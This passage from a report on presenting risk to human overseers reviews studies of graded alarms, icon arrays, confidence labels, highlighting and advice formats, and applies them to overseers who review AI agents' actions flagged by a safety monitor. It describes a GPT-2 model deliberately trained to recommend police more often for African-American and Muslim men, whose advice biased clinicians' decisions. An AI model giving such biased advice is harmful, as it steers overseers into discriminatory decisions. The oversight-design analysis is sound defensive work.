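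Wickens and Colcombe also found that pilots detected conflicts far better with a lower threshold, which seems to contradict the Berlin result. But about half of the aircraft in their experiments were on a conflict course, so about 70% of alerts were real even with the lower threshold. That is close to the figure for the strict Berlin alarm, and students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues answered nearly all alarms when 70% were real. A lower threshold may therefore do little harm while most alarms remain real. (The two thresholds were also tested on different pilots, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement.)

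Graded alarms did worst in a recent experiment on baggage screening. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images, 30% of which contained one. An automatic system labeled each image using either a yes-or-no alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") or a graded alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Each student used both alarms, with a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

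When the system was 90% reliable, students' sensitivity (d′) was 1.87 with the graded alarm and about 2.8 with the yes-or-no alarm. The system alone scored 2.56, so students with the graded alarm would have done better if they had simply followed the system's output. At 70% and 80% reliability, students' sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two alarms.

Zhou suggests that the extra messages confused people when the system was nearly always right. These messages appeared on only about 16 of every 100 images, so the confusion would have to be severe to explain the result. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" and guessed at random on the rest would have had a d′ of about 2.4. The students scored 1.87, so they must have done worse than chance on the uncertain images or overruled the system on some of the clear ones.

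There were only six students at each level of reliability. The difference at 90% was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but its size is very uncertain. Each student contributes a sixth of the average, so one person whose d′ dropped by 3 with the graded alarm would account for half of the gap. The lack of a significant difference at 70% and 80% does not show that the alarms work equally well there. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems, but the support for this comes mainly from interviews and from trust ratings that did not differ significantly. Zhou also recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions. That student was excluded for being less accurate than the system, which is an odd reason because the experiment's main finding is that people did worse than the system.

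Larger experiments suggest that grading makes little difference to people who can see the evidence. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had people judge whether an image made of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid showed 40 people the colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14", and showed another 37 only the colour. It raised d′ by 0.48 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, a negligible difference. Another 36 people who saw the number and earned points for correct answers gained 0.58.

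If people had combined the numbers optimally with their own impressions, their d′ would have been about 1 higher, a large gain. In a follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), Bartlett and McCarley expressed the aid's confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a rating, words, or words with a visual display. Performance was similar with all five formats. People seem to have difficulty weighing someone else's confidence against their own, even when the display is clearer.

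### "Low", "medium" and "high" flags on AI output

Harmful actions by an AI agent are probably much rarer than faults in the Berlin plant, so the strict alarm is harder to copy. The monitor in the earlier example caught 90 of 100 harmful actions among 10,000, but only 15% of its flags were correct. Suppose its developer raises the threshold until 70% are correct. If the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor will catch only 54 of the 100. With 70% of its flags correct, a detector as weak as the one in Berlin would catch about 2.

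The developer could keep both thresholds and call the upper level "high" and the lower one "medium".

| Flag | Actions | Harmful | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77 | 54 | 70% |
| Medium | 508 | 36 | 7% |
| None | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% |

An overseer with a 1% threshold should check everything at both levels. Checking the medium flags takes 508 × 5 minutes, or about 42 hours, and prevents 36 failures that would take 300 hours to repair. But the overseer may treat "medium" as the students treated yellow and miss nearly all 36. The students had a good reason to ignore yellow that doesn't apply to this overseer, who can't tell this from the word "medium".

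The levels would be more useful if each one called for a different response. The developer could name them "accept", "check" and "stop" and put the boundaries at 1% and 90%, the risks at which the best response changes in the earlier example. Other boundaries may still help an overseer who has time for only some of the checks, because they can start with the riskiest actions. The Berlin students also learned what each colour meant from 100 practice cases and were then told the predictive values. Overseers without practice or predictive values have to guess what a flag means, so the flag should include the figure, as in "Check: about 7 in 100 actions with this flag are harmful."

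Developers also need to decide whether "high" refers to the likelihood of harm or to its severity. The graded alarms in these experiments showed only likelihood, but a 0.5% chance of deleting a customer database can deserve a check more than a 20% chance of a misspelt file name. An overseer who sees the first labelled "low" and the second "high" will check the wrong one. One solution is to base the flag on whether the expected loss justifies a check, and to state the likelihood and the possible damage separately.

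Industrial plants have long had trouble with too many urgent alarms. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) describes the 11 minutes before an explosion at a Texaco refinery, when 275 alarms were active and 87% were high priority. EEMUA, an engineering association, recommends that about 5% of alarms be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. These shares are a useful check on whether a system marks too many alarms as urgent, but developers shouldn't enforce them as quotas. If harmful actions became ten times as common, a monitor that always marked the top 5% of its flags as "high" would mark many dangerous actions as only "medium".

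## Icon arrays, charts and highlighted text

A picture in a risk report can show how large a risk is or where in the output it lies. Suppose an AI agent has written a 40-line script to clean up a company's database. Beside the script, the overseer might see a grid of 100 squares with three in red, because about 3% of such scripts fail. Alternatively, they might see red shading on line 27, where the agent was least sure what to write. The grid helps them decide whether to check the script at all, and the shading helps them decide where to start. An overseer who reads the shading correctly can still miss a fault on an unshaded line, such as line 12.

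### Icon arrays and plain numbers

An icon array is a grid with one icon for each case. For a risk of "3 in 100", it shows the 97 harmless cases, which readers would have to imagine if given only the number. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on explaining the risk of broken bones to patients, says that adding an icon array to a number greatly improves understanding, even among people with very poor number skills.

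The review by Ancker and colleagues is less encouraging. It has five findings on whether adding a full array to a frequency such as "3 in 100" helps people find or remember the figure. Two showed an improvement, two no difference and one worse recall. Its eleven findings on replacing numbers with pictures also conflict. People did calculate more accurately from bar charts with the numbers printed on them than from numbers or charts alone.

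Arrays may also make a risk seem smaller. Ancker and colleagues collected nine findings on how likely an event seemed when people saw an array instead of a number. The event seemed less likely in five, and there was no difference in four. They grade this evidence as strong, which seems generous given how evenly the findings split. Showing an array alongside a frequency almost never changed how large or worrying the risk seemed. Adding one to a "1 in X" figure sometimes made the risk seem smaller, which partly corrects that format's tendency to make risks look big.

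An array of 100 icons can't show a 0.4% risk because each icon represents 1%, which is the main problem for an overseer with a 1% threshold. An array of 1,000 can show it, with four red squares for 0.4% and 30 for 3%. However, in one experiment in the review, larger arrays made people more worried about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones.

Arrays are better suited to showing how often a monitor's flags are right. In the earlier example, about 15% of flagged actions were harmful. A grid of 100 flags with 15 in red makes it plain that most flags are false and that ignoring them all would be reckless. (People remember arrays of human figures better than arrays of blocks, which is little help when the cases are database commands.)

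### Pictures that leave out the unaffected cases

Some displays show a risk of 3 in 100 as three red squares, leaving out the other 97. People judge the risk to be larger when they see only these squares than when they read "3 in 100", but they don't worry about it more. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for both findings as strong. Weak evidence also suggests that adding such a row of squares to a written frequency makes people worse at answering questions about it.

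A dashboard with one red symbol for each failed action has the same fault. If one agent has failed 6 times in 2,000 actions and another 3 times in 50, the first has twice as many symbols even though the second's failure rate is 20 times as high.

*Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment about a drug trial in which 5 of 100 treated patients died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated ones. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but a reader who compares 5 with 80 will think it did far more. When people saw only the numbers, 71% of those with poor number skills overestimated the benefit, as did 25% of those with good ones. Trevena and colleagues report that pictures can reduce this error, though whether they help someone depends on how well that person reads graphs.

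Bar charts can have the same problem if the scale stops short of 100%. On an axis that ends at 5%, a 3% risk fills 60% of the height. There is moderate evidence that bar charts make a risk look larger than icon arrays do, but studies comparing bar charts with plain numbers have conflicting results.

A logarithmic number line, on which each step multiplies the risk by ten, can fit both 0.01% and 10%. In five findings, people thought risks were larger or more worrying when shown on such a line than when written as "1 in X". The line also showed other risks for comparison, so it's unclear which feature caused the difference.

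### Animated arrays

In *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024) reviewed 181 studies of health graphics. They found 24 that used animation or interaction, and no strong evidence that any of these approaches worked better than static pictures. Some let people spin a dial or click on squares to see who fell ill, while others shuffled the icons or revealed them in sequence. There are sensible reasons to try such designs, because people judge chances differently when they have experienced events than when they have read about them, and a static grid gives little sense of luck. A few simulations did beat plain numbers, but the people who saw numbers had no picture, so a static one might have done as well.

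In the largest direct comparison, *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) asked 4,198 American adults to choose between two imaginary cancer treatments that worked equally well. Both caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and the other in 14%. Each person saw the risks in one of ten icon arrays, two static and eight animated.

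No animated icon array performed significantly better than a static one with the coloured icons grouped together. Among people who were more comfortable with numbers, 85% chose the better treatment with that static array, compared with 68% when the icons were scattered and they had to press a button to shuffle them. People who were less comfortable with numbers chose correctly about 75% of the time whichever version they saw. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that numerate people count the icons, which is hard to do while they are moving.

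Even with the best static array, only 65% of the more numerate group and 47% of the less numerate group correctly answered the simple question of which treatment had the higher risk of mouth and throat problems. Finding a two-point difference by counting icons seems laborious, but every group saw an array, so the experiment can't show whether "16%" and "14%" alone would have worked better.

### Dotplots for times and amounts

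Some risks are a matter of degree. For example, an agent that is about to move a database might need to report how long the company's website will be offline. If it drew its forecast as a smooth curve, the overseer would have to judge areas under the curve by eye.

A *quantile dotplot* replaces the curve with a few dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, the software divides the forecast into 20 slices of 5% and puts a dot at the middle of each. If the company can tolerate 30 minutes offline and three dots lie beyond that point, the chance of a longer outage is about 15%.

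Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) proposed this display for bus arrival times in *When (ish) is My Bus?* People's estimates of probabilities varied somewhat less with dots than with a smooth curve. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants chose when to catch a bus and earned more money for better choices. With 50 dots, their choices were worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. Plots of the cumulative probability did nearly as well. Sentences about uncertainty did worse, and their results depended on which probability they stated.

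This bus study provides some of the clearest evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions. The task resembles an overseer's, since waiting is undesirable but missing the bus is worse. Sentences probably did worse because "85% chance of arriving after 10:05" is useful only to someone who needs exactly 85%, while a dotplot lets each person read the probability they need.

Fifty dots are too coarse to show rare disasters, though. The last dot sits at the 99th percentile of the forecast, so a 0.5% chance of losing the website for a day would not appear. The agent would have to report that risk separately.

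### Confidence labels on chatbot answers

The simplest picture to add to a chatbot's text is a small sign that rates the whole answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several of these "factuality indicators" on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering, correctly or incorrectly, a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or a drug dose. The space below the answer contained a high- or low-confidence label, a more prominent bubble with the same message, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, sources together with a sentence about confidence, or nothing.

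The signs had very little effect. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62, both on the accurate side of the midpoint. Trust differed slightly between the types of sign and was higher with a confidence label than with a percentage. These differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, as one would expect, because a confidence label adds nothing for someone who knows the answer. Participants rated one screenshot and made no decision, so a label could have more influence on people who see it every day.

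Eight interviews by the same researchers suggest why a percentage might have so little effect. Some interviewees took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it matched the source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked. Someone who thinks 15% of the answer is wrong will want to know which 15%, and one interviewee asked for the doubtful parts to be in bold.

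### Marks on words, reasoning steps or the whole answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested such marks with 192 American adults, most of whom had a degree and none of whom had a medical job. Participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each shown with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Four of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the model's answers or search the web before deciding.

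One group of 48 saw no indication of the model's uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with the main claim in one box, the arguments for and against it in others, and a score on each. The last group saw the text with uncertain words highlighted in red, darker where the model was less sure.

| What participants saw | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d′ |
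|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 0.87 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 1.02 |

Shading the words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73% (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading made people more accepting without clearly making them better at telling the two apart. Final accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant difference. The d′ (discrimination) values are calculated from the unrounded percentages.

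People who saw the reasoning diagram checked less. They clicked links 0.32 times per question, compared with 0.56 in the group that saw no uncertainty information (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34% (odds ratio 0.81). Villavicencio and colleagues describe the link figures as shares of questions, but they are more likely average numbers of clicks, because the margin of error for a related figure runs past 100%. The two search percentages would also give an odds ratio of about 0.63, not the reported 0.81.

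Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat the diagram as a substitute for checking. Twelve people who saw the diagram said they had not verified the answers, compared with five who saw the bar and four who saw shaded words. But the diagram group checked more selectively, searching on 34% of the questions where the AI was wrong and 16% of those where it was right. The group that saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference. The diagram group was about as accurate with less checking, but no faster. On questions that people could settle by searching, skipping checks might have hurt accuracy more.

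The displays also measured different things. The bar and the diagram showed the model's stated uncertainty, while the shading was based on the probability it had assigned to each word while generating the text. A model can split probability between "begin" and "start", although the choice makes no difference to the reader, and assign a high probability to a wrong dose.

The formula for the shading also understates hesitation over long words. Models write such words in pieces, and the researchers averaged the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities. If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the displayed uncertainty is

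1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 29%,

although the chance that the model would have written something else is 1 − 0.36 = 64%.

### Heatmaps, probabilities and explanations

The usual way to highlight an image is with a *heatmap*, a layer of colour over the regions that most influenced the AI. One way to make a heatmap is to black out a small square of the image, measure how much the AI's score for its chosen answer changes, and repeat this across the whole image. The colours therefore show which regions the answer depended on, but not where the AI was unsure or went wrong.

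*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps with other kinds of support. 100 students were given ten visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one missing and eight options to fill the gap. The AI was right on six of the ten, so a student who accepted all its answers would have scored 60%. Students who worked without the AI got 25% right. Those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between seeing the answer on its own and seeing it with a heatmap, a written explanation or a probability for each option.

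The study also measured recovery, the share of the AI's errors where students rejected its answer and found the right one. The table also includes results from a separate experiment, in which 80 students answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test.

| Task and support | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: probabilities | 76% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
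| Puzzles: AI explanation | 84% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Logic: AI's answer only | 63% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: expert explanation | 68% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: AI explanation | 89% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, recovery was more than twice as high with probabilities as with explanations, but the differences across the four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), with only 20 students in each group. If the gap is real, probabilities raise accuracy by 21.3 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 8.4 points when it is right, so they lead to more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 28% of the time (8.4/29.7). As with randomly placed hedges, this is a poor trade for an agent that rarely fails, unless missed failures do serious harm.

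The comparison also involved two different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, produced the answers with explanations, while a specialised puzzle-solving network produced those with probabilities and heatmaps. Students may have found one system's mistakes easier to spot, regardless of format.

The probabilities also contained information the students didn't use. Cohen and colleagues later calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was well ahead of the next, and kept the student's answer otherwise. The calculation reused the same students' answers, so accuracy might be lower with a new group.

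Explanations won clearly on the logic questions. Readers could follow a written argument about a written argument, whereas an explanation of a visual puzzle has to be translated back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful there, because the model, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high ones to wrong answers. (The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy on this task, and one of them is presumably a copying error.)

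Students generally liked the support that worked best for them, but their confidence did not track their accuracy. In a smaller experiment, 27 students solved puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 49%, when they saw a heatmap or explanation. Their confidence rose only at that last stage.

### How a mark can hide other errors

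Someone with limited time who looks harder at the marked parts will look less hard at the rest. Suppose an overseer normally catches half of the errors in a script, wherever they are. With shading, they catch 80% of the errors in shaded lines but only 30% of those elsewhere. If a share s of the errors lies in shaded lines, the shading helps only when

0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) > 0.5, or s > 40%.

If only a fifth of the errors are in shaded lines, the overseer catches 40% of all errors, fewer than with no shading.

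Highlighting can also hide a risk that is spread across many claims. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, software that shades only claims with more than a 10% chance of error will shade nothing, even though the answer has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

A radiography experiment gives some support to this account. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They gave an opinion on each image, saw the AI's heatmap and then gave another opinion. After viewing all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence and answered again. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

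| Examinations | Correct before AI | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, seen by students | 63% | 51% | 60% |
| Abnormal, seen by qualified staff | 68% | 65% | 85% |
| Normal, seen by everyone | 48% | 49% | 53% |

On abnormal examinations, the fall in accuracy after people saw the heatmap was statistically significant for the two groups combined. People had evidently abandoned some correct findings. If heatmaps drew their eyes away from fractures, accuracy should fall most where the AI was wrong, because the heatmap may have highlighted the wrong place. Accuracy fell from 62% to 59% in those cases and stayed at 49% where the AI was right, but the fall was not statistically significant. People may also have taken a faint heatmap as a sign that nothing was wrong, without looking anywhere new.

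The rise after the diagnosis is harder to interpret. The earlier opinions were about single images and the last one was about the whole examination. A fracture may show in one view and not in another, so some people could have been marked wrong for reporting no fracture in an image where none was visible. Their accuracy might have risen at the last step without any help from the AI.

The word-shading results fit the account less well. People who saw shaded words accepted more wrong answers, as it predicts, but they also accepted more right ones. Skimming the unshaded text could explain both, since skimmers would also raise fewer mistaken doubts. But people who saw shaded words didn't search or follow links significantly less than people who were shown no uncertainty information. They may have been reassured that most of the words were unshaded. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment with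 the opposite result, in which highlighting uncertain text made people reject more wrong answers and more right ones. In both cases the marks seem to have changed how cautious people were in general, and whether they become more or less cautious may depend on how much of the text is red.

The meaning of the mark probably matters more. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues compared two kinds of highlighting on AI-written code. People finished faster when the pieces a programmer was most likely to edit were highlighted, but highlighting the pieces the model had given the lowest probability brought no benefit.

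None of these experiments recorded whether the errors people missed were inside or outside the highlighted text. A direct test would plant errors in both places and count how many of them people find, with and without highlighting. A developer can check part of this without participants by counting how many of the faulty lines in an agent's past failures the highlighting would have covered. If it would have covered only one in five, the highlighting is more likely to mislead an overseer than to help.

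## Recommendations, descriptions and the framing of a risk

Suppose a monitor estimates a 3% risk of failure for a command that deletes old log files. Its report to the overseer could take one of three forms:

- a recommendation: "Check this command before it runs."
- a description: "This command may delete files that another program needs."
- a list of alternatives: "Delete the files, archive them, or leave them in place."

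Researchers call recommendations *prescriptive* and descriptions *descriptive*. A recommendation depends on how harmful an error would be and how much work a check takes, as well as on the risk. In the earlier example, where a check takes 5 minutes and a failure wastes 500, "Check this command" is good advice at a 3% risk. But if this particular failure would waste only 50 minutes, the threshold for checking rises from 1% to 10%, and the overseer should let the command run. An overseer who sees only the recommendation can't tell how much lost time the developer assumed.

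*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that descriptions leave value judgements to the person making the decision, although they aren't neutral. Even a yes-or-no flag needs a threshold, and a developer has to decide which dangers it covers.

### Flags and recommendations in mental health emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommendations with flags in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions said to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white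 or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group had no AI advice. The other four had advice from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, in either an unbiased version or one trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training the model to be biased took only 2,000 short example sentences. Two groups, one for each version, saw recommendations such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two saw a flag for risk of violence where the model would have recommended the police, and no flag where it would have recommended medical help.

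The table shows how the man's race and religion affected the odds that participants called the police. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If someone would call the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would call for about 40% of African-American men.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendations | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
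| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American vs white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the odds ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. The advantage of flags over recommendations is clearer for religion than for race, where the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be chance, judging by the published margins of error.

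### Better judgement or weaker influence

Flags could have prevented the bias because they let people judge the advice, or because people paid less attention to them. The second table helps distinguish these explanations by showing how much the odds of calling the police rose when the AI suggested it.

| Odds ratio for following the AI | Unbiased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
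|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 1.18 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Flags had no statistically significant effect on non-experts with either model. The non-experts seem to have avoided the bias by ignoring the flags, so they would probably have missed good warnings too.

Clinicians followed the unbiased flags somewhat but not the biased ones, which could mean that they judged the advice. But the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline statistically significant. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it suggested calling the police more often overall. Clinicians could react this way without recognising which flags were wrong, much as people ignore an alarm that sounds too often. The experiment also didn't score decisions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether flags made them more accurate.

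In an interview for *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022), Adam said that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people consider the situation for themselves. Another difference is that participants given recommendations saw advice on every call, whereas those given flags saw nothing when the model rated the risk as low. An explicit suggestion to send medical help probably influences people more than a missing flag.

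Weakening all advice equally is useful only if the advice is bad enough. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the AI is right in a share s of disagreements, and the person switches to its answer in a share f of them, regardless of who is right. Compared with never switching, the gain in correct decisions per disagreement is

fs − f(1 − s) = f(2s − 1).

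The net gain in correct decisions is positive when the AI is right in more than half of its disagreements with the overseer. If people switch in 60 of 100 disagreements after a recommendation and in 20 after a flag, an AI that is right in 70 of the 100 adds 24 correct decisions with recommendations and 8 with flags. If it is right in only 30, recommendations lead to 24 fewer correct decisions and flags to 8 fewer. So if both kinds of error are equally harmful, a format that only weakens advice helps when the AI is wrong in most disagreements and does harm when it is right in most of them.

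### One treatment or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether less directive advice protects doctors from a poor AI. They asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat imaginary patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give or remove and what dose to give of a drug that raises blood pressure. A panel of five experts rated every possible decision. The researchers picked complex cases because their AI was weaker on these, although it did better than doctors overall in past records.

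Each physician saw one kind of advice and also decided one case without advice. "Options to consider" were the two or three treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death, and "options to avoid" were the one to three with the highest.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
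| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a direct recommendation, although most of the recommendations were poor. The difference between recommending options and naming options to avoid was statistically significant, but no kind of advice differed significantly from no advice.

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to what they call "advice adaptation". They placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and the drug on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment in 39% of cases, compared with 26% without advice, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was good, they chose a neighbouring treatment in 21% of cases, compared with 49% without advice. The researchers conclude that physicians adjusted the advice according to its quality.

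The results also fit a simpler account, in which every recommendation, good or bad, shifts people's choices one step towards it. Without advice, about half of the physicians were already one step from the good recommendations, so this shift would move many of them onto the recommended treatment. Most were more than one step from the poor recommendations, so it would move many of them to a treatment next to the recommended one. Treatments next to a poor recommendation were far more often optimal than those further away, so physicians could have benefited from the shift without recognising that the advice was poor.

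Under either account, the benefit depends on being able to change the advice. An overseer who can edit an agent's command might change "delete logs older than 30 days" to "delete logs older than 90 days", which isn't possible if they can only accept or reject the command.

Some physicians found it frustrating when the AI listed conflicting treatments with similar confidence, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Warnings against a treatment could also mislead physicians. When the AI wrongly listed good treatments as ones to avoid, physicians chose them in 4% of cases, compared with 16% without advice.

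### Plain answers, lists of diagnoses and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans, typing in each diagnosis themselves. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in one of three formats. The plain answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The *differential diagnosis* listed five possible diagnoses from most to least likely, each with a short justification. The third format gave a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation of how the model reached it.

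The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the model's explanation was right.

| Format | Model correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) | Agreed when model was right | Agreed when model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
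| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the plain answer by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7, both statistically significant differences. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the plain answer doesn't. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the plain answer, and did better mainly because they accepted more of the correct ones.

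The radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning also had better advice, since the model was right on 16 of the 20 cases in that format and on 15 when it gave a plain answer. That extra case could explain up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. On those cases, radiologists scored 90% with plain answers, 96% with lists and 94% with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 78% without AI. This check may exclude the cases where format mattered most, so it doesn't disprove the effect, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

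A list of possible answers may encourage people to stop looking for others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, although the right one was missing in a fifth of the cases. An overseer who reads three possible causes of a failed test could likewise overlook the real cause if it isn't listed.

An earlier experiment found a large benefit from showing several possibilities. For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists, to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. When they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve their accuracy. Three of the seven diagnoses were malignant, so "84% malignant" didn't tell people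 which one to choose. Tschandl and colleagues point out that a single figure may still suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

This list always included the right answer because it covered every permitted one, but it could still mislead people. When the researchers switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first, the typical gain of 9.5 points became a loss of 6.3 points, and even experts did worse.

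Two other experiments found no significant effect of format on the quality of decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compared a recommendation, evidence alone, both together, and "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against each option without recommending one. It measured decision quality with the Brier score, the average squared error of people's probability estimates, so lower is better. People scored 0.173 with the recommendation alone, 0.230 with evaluative AI and 0.200 with no help, but these differences could be due to chance.

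In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with explanations laid out as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. They got about 96% to 98% of the diagnoses right, so the layout had little room to improve accuracy. Decision trees took the least mental effort, flowcharts took the most time, and the clinicians trusted highlighted text most.

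### "Halves the failure rate"

A description can push people towards an action without recommending it. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), from the Making Numbers Meaningful review, reports strong evidence that people lean towards an option after reading that most others chose it or an anecdote about someone it helped. So "most users run this command" could act as a recommendation, even if those users had less to lose.

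The choice of number can also influence people's decisions. Suppose a precaution cuts an agent's failures from 2 in 1,000 actions to 1 in 1,000. The *relative* reduction is 50%, so the agent can truthfully report that the precaution "halves the failure rate". The *absolute* reduction is 0.1 percentage points, which sounds negligible. A third measure is how many actions the precaution must be applied to in order to prevent one failure. This is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, or 1,000 here. Doctors call the equivalent figure for patients the *number needed to treat*.

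Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on the absolute reduction in risk. If it takes 5 minutes per action and a failure wastes 500 minutes, it saves time only when it lowers the risk of failure by more than 1 percentage point.

| Failure rate before and after | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Actions per failure prevented | Average time saved per action, before the 5-minute cost |
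|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 50% | 10 points | 10 | 50 minutes |
| 2% to 1% | 50% | 1 point | 100 | 5 minutes |
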